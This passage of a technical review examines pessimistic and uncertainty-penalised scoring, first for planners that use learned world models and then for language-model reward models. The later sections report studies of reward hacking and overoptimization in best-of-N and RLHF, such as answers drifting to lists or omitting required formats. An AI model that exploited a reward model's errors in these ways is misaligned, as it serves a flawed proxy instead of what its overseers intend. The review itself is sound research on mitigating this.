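The collision predictor is a small network trained on about 50,000 state-action pairs, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The lidar term uses the distance from each predicted position to the nearest obstacle, with the obstacles held at their observed positions.

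Across about 50,000 visited states, disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle. Near moving obstacles, the correlation was −0.06. Wang's explanation is that an obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has detected it, so the models agree near it. They disagree more in open areas with little training data. Suppose an open route has a predicted cost of 10 and a disagreement of 2, while a narrow gap has a predicted cost of 11 and a disagreement of 0.5. With κ = 1, the scores are 12 and 11.5, so the planner takes the gap.

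The correlations for separate regions are hard to check. Wang defines closeness as the negative of the lidar distance, so it can't be positive, but then selects states near obstacles by requiring a closeness above 0.8.

The increase in collisions is also uncertain. Each setting had 200 episodes, so if the episodes were independent, the rise from 26 to 34 percent would be about 1.75 standard errors. Wang used the same starting layouts in every setting, which may make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of this difference. The gap between 34 percent with the disagreement penalty and 14 percent with the collision predictor is much too large to be due to chance.

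The ensemble had only three members. Wang also doesn't specify which of four world models produced these results. In a separate comparison, the planner collided in 12, 14, 18 and 38 percent of episodes with the four models, and none of these rates matches the 26 percent here.

Wang's result is also limited because the planner's cost had no collision term. With κ = 0, the planner headed for the goal regardless of obstacles, so the disagreement penalty had to serve as the collision cost. In an ordinary pessimistic score, the predicted cost would already include collisions, and the penalty would allow for errors in that prediction. The result is therefore good evidence against using disagreement to measure danger, but weaker evidence against using it to correct predicted costs.

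Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden variables and hard constraints. Removing the moving obstacles, the abrupt collision penalty or the restriction to lidar eliminated the mismatch. Wang says disagreement penalties behave more sensibly in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics.

Wang recommends testing any risk signal on held-out data with known outcomes and rejecting it if its correlation with harm is below 0.3 or its AUROC is below 0.65. Disagreement would have fallen below both thresholds here. The test requires examples of harm, though, which may only be available in simulation if a real crash is unacceptable.

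### Plans on which the members agree by chance

The uncertainty estimate $u_i$ also has errors, so the optimizer's curse applies to the penalty too. A planner that minimises $\hat{C}_i + \kappa u_i$ favours plans for which this sum is too low because the cost or the uncertainty is underestimated.

Five ensemble members can closely agree by chance, even when their predictions are uncertain. If their predictions are independent and normally distributed, their sample standard deviation falls below 30 percent of its true value about 1.4 percent of the time. Among 9,000 unrelated candidates, about 130 would therefore receive less than 30 percent of the proper penalty. With 20 members, the chance drops to about one in ten million. Real candidates resemble each other, so a search has fewer independent chances of finding an under-penalized plan, but once CEM finds one, it samples more plans nearby.

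This may partly explain why the measures that Lu and colleagues tested tracked the true error less well on policies trained to exploit the runner's model. One way to check is to train an extra network and keep it out of the planner. If its predictions for the chosen plans fall outside the ensemble's spread much more often than its predictions for random candidates, the search is probably finding plans on which the ensemble agrees by accident. The extra network won't reveal a mistake that it shares with the ensemble.

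### Good plans that the penalty rules out

Suppose all the recorded drives follow a slow route with a cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.2. A shortcut has a predicted and true cost of 4 but an uncertainty of 5. With κ = 2, the slow route scores 10.4 and the shortcut 14, so the planner never tries the shortcut. This mistake is harder to notice than a crash, because a rejected plan produces no failure to investigate.

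*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) compared pessimistic rules on world models that generate video. The tasks included kicking a simulated ball, moving a block with a simulated arm, and pushing blocks on a table in simulation and on real recordings. The recorded controller usually took one default action. Regret in the table is 0 for the best available action and 1 for an average random action.

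| Average regret | 5% of recordings depart from the default | 25% depart from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model and planner | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Penalty on the spread of one model's rollouts | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Pessimistic bound from ten models | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| Kim and colleagues' full method | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Penalising the spread of one model's rollouts increased regret with the more varied recordings. The ten-model bound made no difference with those recordings and was somewhat better with the less varied ones. The standard planner already favoured actions common in the recordings, so extra caution helped less than it would in a plain search.

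### The edge-of-reach problem

Much of the evidence for disagreement penalties comes from training policies on recorded data. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that preventing model exploitation is not the main reason the penalties work there.

These methods start short simulated rollouts from recorded states and use them to train a value function Q, which estimates the return that follows an action. Each update moves

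$$Q(s,a) \quad\text{towards}\quad r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, π the policy and γ a discount slightly below 1. The update relies on the value at s′ being roughly right. A state is at the edge of reach if a rollout can arrive there on its last step but never earlier, whatever the policy does. Training uses the value of such a state as a target but never updates it.

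Suppose a robot moves at most one unit per step, the recordings cover positions 0 to 10, and every rollout lasts five steps. Position 15 can only appear at the end of a rollout. If the network gives it a value of 100 when the true value is 10, and rewards are small, the network learns a value near 99 for position 14. The error then spreads back to position 13 and earlier positions, and the policy moves toward position 15 because its estimated value is highest.

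To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties vanished, and the methods failed on most of the benchmark environments. They also examined training on a learned model without a penalty. The simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones, but it would have taken rewards of about 100 million to explain the estimated values. They conclude that the penalties had been suppressing overestimated values at the edge of reach as a side effect. Their own method, RAVL, applies pessimism directly to the value estimates and still works with perfect dynamics.

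The experiment with true dynamics shows that bad values can ruin training without any model error, but not that model errors are harmless. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested scored plans by distance to a goal image, with no learned value function, and several still chose plans that worked only in the model. A penalty's success in policy training is weak evidence of how well it would protect such a planner.

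The argument does apply to planners that add a learned value to the end of each plan. These planners search for final states with good values, including states where the value function is poorly trained. The dynamics models may agree perfectly on how to reach those states, which makes the penalty on their disagreement zero. The score therefore also needs a penalty on disagreement among several value networks, as in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*. A fixed value function doesn't get worse during planning, but the search can still select states where it is already wrong.

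### Staying close to recorded actions

Another approach scores how unusual a plan is instead of how much the models disagree. In their 2019 study, Boney and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on the same recordings as the dynamics model. The autoencoder is a network g that receives a short window x of states and actions with random noise added, and learns to recover the original. The planner then scores a plan by

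$$\tilde{C} = \hat{C} + \kappa \sum_t \lVert g(x_t) - x_t \rVert^2.$$

A well-trained network moves its input towards more common data, so it changes an unusual window more than a typical one. If the data are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best network returns 0.8x. An input of 1 then gets a penalty of 0.04, and an input of 4 gets a penalty of 0.64.

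Boney and colleagues found that the penalty improved planning with both gradient-based and sampling-based methods. However, it can miss bad plans. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the network may not shift a plan down the middle towards either side, so that plan can get almost no penalty. The method also rules out good unfamiliar plans, and it can't detect a fault present in all the recordings.

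A planner can also limit its candidates to small changes to the actions of a policy that already works fairly well. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The policy controls the robot until a learned value indicates that the task has stopped progressing. CEM then searches near the policy's proposed action for a short correction, after which the policy takes over again.

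Each candidate action sequence has 60 numbers, six for each of ten steps (the planner does not vary the gripper command). In the recordings, 13 combinations of these numbers account for 98 percent of the variation, and the planner varies its candidates only along those 13. This excludes many action sequences that the model was never trained on, without requiring an estimate of uncertainty.

Over 3,000 trials on ten simulated tasks, the interventions raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 percent. They turned 369 of the policy's failures into successes and 102 of its successes into failures. On a real robot, the success rate for opening a lunchbox rose from 40 to 60 percent.

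To test the sampling method, Crosby and colleagues replaced the 13 directions with noise that varies smoothly over time, which lowered success on four tasks from 80.9 to 76.2 percent. They don't report a test of searching far from the policy's action, so it isn't clear how much the policy contributed. They also note that their sampling reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. On one task, the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle that the robot sometimes knocked over, and success fell by one point.

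### Training on adversarial examples

Retraining the model on plans that a search would choose can reduce the prediction errors themselves. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compares two ways to do this. The first adds the planner's own trajectories to the training data after a simulator corrects their outcomes. The second, adversarial training, needs no simulator. It finds a small change to the action and encoded state in each recorded transition that increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite the change.

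| Success with replanning | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on planner's trajectories | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training helped on every task, while training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so the gradient planner had fewer poor solutions to get stuck in. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the gain on Push-T amounts to eight trials.

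These results may not carry over to CEM, which doesn't follow gradients. The paper tests the retrained models only with gradient-based planning, and on PointMaze, CEM with the original model already had almost no gap between the predicted and true distance to the goal. Pandya and Tian and colleagues provide better evidence for sampling-based planners. Pandya's training on simulated branches improved the planner's choices, as did Tian and colleagues' corrected labels on Wall.

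Adversarial training also assumes that the changed action has the same result as the original. This is reasonable for tiny changes, but it would teach the model something false if a small movement determined whether a gripper touched a block. In the paper's tests on Wall, success sometimes dropped sharply when the changes to the encoded state were too large.

### Certifying a decision

Kim and colleagues also offer a way to decide when not to trust a model. Their method, CURE, compares the planner's choice with each alternative action and takes account of how often both occur in the recordings. In terms of costs, and for a planner that picks one action i outright, the condition against an alternative j simplifies to

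$$\hat{C}_j - \hat{C}_i + \tau \;>\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{p_i} + \frac{1}{p_j}},$$

where ε is the model's typical error on held-out recordings, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are how often the recorded controller took each action in similar situations, and τ is the regret that the engineer will tolerate. CURE certifies the decision if the condition holds against every alternative with enough data.

With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0, certification requires a difference in predicted cost of 0.2 between two equally common actions. The required difference rises to 0.46 if one action makes up 95 percent of the recordings and the other 5 percent, and to 1.42 if the split is 99.5 and 0.5 percent. A rare alternative makes certification harder even if the planner picks the common action, because the alternative might be much better than the model predicts. A disagreement penalty would instead lead the planner to pick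 the common action.

On the simulated block-pushing task, the 22 percent of decisions that CURE certified had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. High quality in the generated video did not identify low-regret decisions, as the 22 percent with the best video quality had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

For uncertified decisions, CURE may retrain the model with more weight on rare actions, average more rollouts, or collect new recordings. When only 0.5 percent of recordings departed from the default action, collecting 300 new ones where coverage was missing cut regret from 0.73 to about 0.3. Collecting them where the model was most uncertain reduced regret only to 0.38, no better than recording the old controller for longer. Uniform collection did almost as well as CURE's rule of targeting missing coverage, because nearly every action lacked data.

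CURE chooses one action from a set, and extending it to long plans would be hard. If a planner is twice as likely as the recorded controller to take each of 25 actions, it is about 34 million times as likely to take the whole sequence, so almost no plan could be certified. Since ε comes from held-out recordings, the certificate would probably not have detected the label fault on Wall.

### Actions that can't be undone

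Handling uncertainty explicitly takes extra computation and can take extra experiments. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested when this extra work is worthwhile, using a language-model agent that controls a robot. The agent starts with a physics engine and writes code for whatever is missing, such as glue that hardens or balloons that lift a box. From its experiments, it estimates a range of plausible values for unknown quantities, such as how long the glue takes to harden. It then simulates each candidate plan with many values drawn from that range and prefers the plan that succeeds most often.

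| Runs solved | EMPIRIC | Single best estimates only | No fitted range of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five simulated tasks | 25 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Balloons only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the Balloons task, the agent has to release balloons so that a box settles at the right height. It can't undo a release, and a balloon bursts if it hits the ceiling. All five Balloons failures in the table were bursts. In two other tasks, heating water and steering a ball with fans, the reduced versions solved every run, sometimes in fewer steps. Cautious actions worked over a wide range of conditions in those tasks, so precise knowledge mattered less.

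With five runs per task, a difference between five and three successes could easily be chance. The reduced agents also sometimes rebuilt the missing methods, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But where the failures occurred fits the earlier evidence that replanning can hide bad plans. A robot that can try again loses some time after a poor prediction, but bursting a balloon ends the attempt.

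One pair of Balloons runs also suggests that past prediction errors can help guard against errors shared by all the simulated draws. The agent with single estimates relied on a simulation that showed 15 millimetres of clearance below the ceiling, although earlier releases had risen higher than predicted. The full version used its previous prediction errors to reject a release with a small margin. Errors measured on executed plans include the shared errors, so they can justify a larger safety margin than disagreement alone.

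Experiments can also keep a penalty from permanently ruling out a good unfamiliar plan. In a test on a real robot, the agent had to use a fan of unknown force to move a domino to a target. It first blew at the domino its simulations disagreed about most. After two gusts, it planned a collision between two dominoes and predicted a slide of 10.1 ± 2.3 centimetres. The measured slide was 9.9 centimetres. Disagreement was a useful guide here to what to test because a failed gust did no damage.

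| Failure | Error in the penalty | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| All members share an error | Too low for some bad plans | Correct the training data; set safety margins from errors on executed plans |
| Uncertainty is high away from the danger | Too high for safe plans and too low for dangerous ones | Add a direct cost for harm, such as obstacle distance or a predictor trained on past outcomes |
| The search finds accidental agreement | Too low for the chosen plan | Use more members; check with a network kept out of the search; sample near a trusted policy |
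| A good plan is unfamiliar | Too high for that plan | Collect data where coverage is missing; run experiments where failure does no harm; lower κ |

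## Pessimistic scoring against learned reward models

Language models often produce answers by a search much like a planner's. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It is one kind of learned evaluator, a trained model whose score a search optimises in place of the real goal.

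Higher rewards are better, so a pessimistic score subtracts uncertainty from the reward, whereas it would add uncertainty to a cost. If $\hat{R}_i$ is the reward model's score for answer i and $u_i$ estimates its uncertainty, the pessimistic score is $\hat{R}_i - \kappa u_i$. The optimizer's curse still applies, because the highest score tends to go to an answer that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N resembles a single iteration of CEM, since all N candidates come from an unchanged language model.

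### A penalty for untypical answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the uncertainty with one extra network instead of an ensemble. Their method, which they call caution, works like this:

1. Freeze the first ten layers of the reward model. Their output, a vector of features for a prompt and an answer, is the target.
2. Let the language model answer up to 5,000 training prompts. Nobody has to label these answers.
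3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's features on those answers.
4. For each new candidate, use the squared difference between the two networks' outputs as $u_i$.
5. Put rewards and penalties on the same scale, combine them, and return the answer with the best total.

The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so it should make larger errors on unusual ones. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus to steer an agent towards unfamiliar states.

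The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and a small reward model called OASST. The predictor trained only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. For each method, the table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| | Reward alone: best N | N = 512 | Reward with penalty: best N | N = 512 | Penalty alone: best N | N = 512 |
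|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and improved accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5 percent is relative, measured from the final result without the penalty to the best result with it. Yu and colleagues also say that accuracy with the penalty keeps rising with N, but it ends 1.5 points below its peak.

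The weights in the experiments range from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), so the score is evidently a weighted average of reward and penalty. The best weight, 0.8, then corresponds to κ = 4. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar results on GSM8K.

The penalty was less useful when the predictor was more accurate. Predictors built like the reward model reproduced its features best, but their final accuracy was 78.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for simpler predictors. This is probably because a strong predictor also reproduces the features of the unusual answers that the penalty is meant to catch, which lowers the penalty on them.

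### When the penalty works better alone

On BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best without the reward model. Adding the reward cut accuracy at N = 512 from 22.1 to 11.0 percent. When the reward model was used alone, its highest-scoring answer was correct less than 2 percent of the time.

Pessimistic scoring can't correct the errors of such a reward model, because it relies on the rewards being roughly right except where $u_i$ is large. Accuracy fell as N grew, which, by Bakshi and Bose's condition for planners, suggests that predicted and true reward were negatively correlated among the answers with the highest predicted reward.

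Without the reward, the method returns the most typical answer. This works if typical answers are right more often than unusual ones, which is also why a majority vote can help. However, the method is better at avoiding bad answers than at finding exceptional ones. On BigBench-Hard, its accuracy at N = 512 was slightly below its peak.

On GSM8K, the penalty alone reached 80.3 percent at N = 512, so the reward contributed less than one point of the 9.6-point improvement. Much of the rest may come from formatting. The prompt specified that the final number should follow four hash signs, and Yu and colleagues note that many answers to the easier problems were right but didn't use this format. In their example of reward hacking, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required format first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

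If the grading counts badly formatted answers as wrong, a method that favours the usual format gains accuracy without choosing better reasoning. Regrading the answers with a more lenient formatting rule would separate the effect of format from that of reasoning, and would show how much of the collapse on BigBench-Hard comes from wrong reasoning.

### The limits of the linear theory

Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty beats best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a vector of normally distributed features. The true reward is a weighted sum of some of these, the familiar ones. The reward model has the correct weights for the familiar features, but it also gives weight to unfamiliar features that don't matter. If ρ is the standard deviation of the resulting error divided by that of the true reward, then best-of-N achieves

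$$E[R_{\text{chosen}}] = \frac{E[R_{\text{best}}]}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the true reward of the best candidate. For ρ = 1 this is 71 percent of the best reward, as in the earlier example with equal errors. With the penalty, the shortfall stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. The best available reward keeps growing as N increases, so the penalised score eventually wins.

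In this setting, the true reward of the answer that best-of-N returns also keeps growing with N, so the theory doesn't reproduce the decline that the penalty is meant to prevent. The theory also assumes that unfamiliar features never affect the true reward, which rules out good unfamiliar answers.

The theory also differs from the experiments in its training data. It assumes that the predictor learns from answers with only familiar features, although the language model's own answers also have unfamiliar ones. The experiments train the predictor on the language model's own answers. Under the theory's assumptions, this would teach the predictor the unfamiliar features too, and the penalty would vanish.

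Even where the assumptions hold, the advantage may appear only when N is too large to be practical. Suppose N = 512, and the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1. The best candidate has a true reward of about 3.0, and best-of-N achieves 2.2. With one unfamiliar feature and κ = 1, the smallest weight the proof allows, the penalised score achieves about 2.9. But with 1,000 unfamiliar features that vary equally, only one of which affects the reward model, it achieves about 1.9, because the penalty mostly measures irrelevant differences, which add noise to the ranking.

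This may be why the choice of features mattered so much in practice. Accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.0 to 74.9 percent when the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's features. The reward model's features probably emphasise differences that affect its scores. Yu and colleagues present the theory as an illustration, not a realistic model of language.

### Ensembles of reward models

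Earlier work used ensembles, as in control. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the ground truth and used its labels to train five much smaller reward models. In some runs, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters. They compared the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus κ times the variance.

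In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers, the plain average led to a decline when the labels were noisy, while the lowest score and the variance penalty led to no decline with either clean or noisy labels. All three improved the final result over a single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

The cautious scores were less effective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model itself to write answers that score well. Using PPO, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious scores reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance fell.

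Because the same model supplied the labels and defined the truth, this experiment couldn't detect errors that ensemble members share from a consistent bias in the labels. Human raters who favour long answers, for example, would give every member a bias towards long answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

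The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models that were pretrained separately each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. On summaries of Reddit posts, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3 percent of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90 percent.

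Most of this gain came from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score made little further difference, and the plain average was usually at or near the top. Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the reward models on a common scale before they could take the lowest score. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so one model's scores may all be ten points higher than another's. The lowest score would then always come from the same model.

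Some errors remained because all ensemble members made them. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half the answers in a dialogue task were lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. In language models, these errors correspond to the shared error $m_i$, which a disagreement penalty can't detect.

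Reward models can also share an error when the labels aren't biased. Raters apparently didn't favour lists, so the models must have extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data.

Ensembles also take more computation, though less when their members share more of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites one design in which all members share a network and differ only in their last layer. It also cites a comparison in which members with small trainable additions throughout the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a linear layer. This fits the result on pretraining, since members that share more of the network have fewer ways to differ.

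### Pessimism during training

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the ensemble scores that Coste and colleagues compared from one formula,

$$\tilde{R} = -\beta \log E\left[e^{-\hat{R}/\beta}\right],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards for one answer. A large β gives the plain average and a small β the lowest score. In between, the formula is approximately the average minus the variance divided by 2β. This is the exponential average that rewards uncertain plans in MPPI, with the sign reversed so that it penalises them.

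If two reward models give an answer 6 and 2, the combined score is 3.8 at β = 10, 2.7 at β = 1 and 2.1 at β = 0.1. Choosing between the three earlier scores therefore means choosing how cautious to be.

Other methods change how much each answer counts during training. In the common method GRPO, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the others in the group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how reliable each reward is, reweights the answers accordingly, and reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. It calibrates its estimates with conformal prediction, which ordinarily relies on new cases resembling the calibration data. Training moves the answers away from that data, much as a planner's search moves away from the recordings.

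*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers a reward when either the ensemble members or the human annotators disagree about it. It reports 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents in simple grid worlds, and also tests simulated robots. These experiments are weak evidence that the method would work for language models. Disagreement among annotators, like aleatoric uncertainty, may persist no matter how many labels they provide, so discounting for it also lowers the reward for good answers that divide opinion.

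A third approach builds the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) first trains a reward model in the ordinary way, then repeatedly selects answers that score highly under the current model and updates the model to be pessimistic. In principle, a language model can then be trained against this reward model without a KL penalty. Like adversarial training of a world model, the loop exposes the reward model to the candidates that a search would find. Whether the reward model resists a longer search depends on which answers the loop has already found.

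These methods all need a good estimate of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares existing ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models and examines how the models' design and training affect the estimates, as Lu and colleagues did for dynamics models.

### Staying near the base model

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) limit how far selection can move from the language model's usual answers, without estimating each answer's uncertainty. They measure the reward model by its average error on those usual answers, which can hide rare faults, as it does for a dynamics model. They prove that this error, together with how often the language model produces good answers, limits what any selection method can guarantee.

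Best-of-N does badly when the reward model's errors are rare but large. Suppose 1 percent of answers are worthless but score 1.0, another 1 percent are excellent and score 0.9, and the rest are ordinary and score 0.5. With N = 512, at least one worthless answer appears 99.4 percent of the time, and best-of-N returns one whenever that happens.

Huang and colleagues instead penalise the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when selection makes some answers much more likely than before. If $p_0(y)$ is the language model's probability of answer y and η the weight of the penalty, the best distribution is

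$$p(y) = p_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{R}(y) - b}{2\eta}\right),$$

with b set so that the probabilities add up to 1. With η = 0.05, the worthless answers rise from 1 percent to 5.9 percent and stay there however many samples the program draws. The method approximates this distribution by accepting or rejecting samples at random.

The weights grow linearly with the reward, so a high score has limited influence. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) contrasts these linear weights with a softer form of best-of-N that weights answers by $e^{\hat{R}/\lambda}$, as MPPI weights plans. With λ = 0.05 and enough samples, the exponential weights would return a worthless answer 88 percent of the time.

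The same example shows why Yu and colleagues consider the χ² method too cautious. The method returns an excellent answer only 4.9 percent of the time, because it restrains good and bad answers alike. A penalty that lowered only the worthless answers' scores by 0.5 would let best-of-N return an excellent answer 99.4 percent of the time. Lowering the excellent answers' scores by the same amount would remove this benefit.

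In Huang and colleagues' experiments, their method avoided the decline on GSM8K as N grew and in several cases beat best-of-N. Yu and colleagues point out, though, that it rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The method is optimal for someone who knows only the reward model's average error, but someone who can tell which answers the model misjudges can do better.

Hsu and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the prompt. If few answers score near the maximum, a cautious rule seldom returns one of them, so they favour a rule closer to best-of-N. If many do, they expect a hard search to exploit the reward model's errors, so they recommend more caution. Their method estimates how common high scores are from the scores for each prompt, and they report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But an easy prompt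 with many excellent answers can produce the same scores as one with many overrated answers, so the scores alone aren't enough to judge whether the high-scoring answers are good.

Trusted labels can make that distinction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection gets stronger, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, labelled answers at a few values of N can locate the peak. This is like choosing when to stop CEM by testing on separate problems, and it has the same weakness if different prompts peak at different values of N.

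### Where the comparison with control breaks down

A controller measures the world after each action, so even a planner with a wrong model starts its next search from the true state. A returned answer is more like a plan carried out without replanning. If a summary leaves out an important fact, the reader may never notice, and no measurement corrects the omission. Some answers can be checked, such as a program with tests or a formal proof, and a failed check can trigger another attempt.

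Obtaining a trusted label for an answer corresponds to executing a plan, so the adversarial rate applies here too. It is the share of prompts solved at some value of N that are not solved at the largest N. If the program draws one set of 512 answers and picks the highest-scoring of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, the pick changes at each doubling with probability one half. Testing ten values of N then takes only about 5.5 labels per prompt on average, or 275 for 50 prompts.

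Labels are often less certain than a simulator's result. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent between human annotators. With labels this noisy, an answer can appear to fail at a larger N by chance, so an evaluation needs several raters per answer or a comparison with how often the same rater changes a verdict. The reward model can also be retrained on new labels during RLHF, as a dynamics model is retrained on new trials. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help with such retraining.

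Robot control and language model training both have models that share errors, but a robot's movement provides evidence from outside the model's training data, which a second reward model may not. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained language models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a separate language model that wasn't. The separate language model detected more reward hacking. Two evaluators with the same preference data or the same base model can agree on an answer for the same wrong reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

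Training also searches much harder than selection does. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 5.2 for N = 512 and only 8.4 for N = 12,500. An overrated answer has to appear by chance among the N samples before the program can return it. RLHF changes the language model, as CEM changes its sampling distribution, so an answer that was once extremely rare can become common. A trick that earns reward on one prompt can also spread to others. Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF moved much further from the original model than best-of-N did, and that the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. A penalty that works for selection can therefore be too weak for training, as Coste and colleagues found with PPO.
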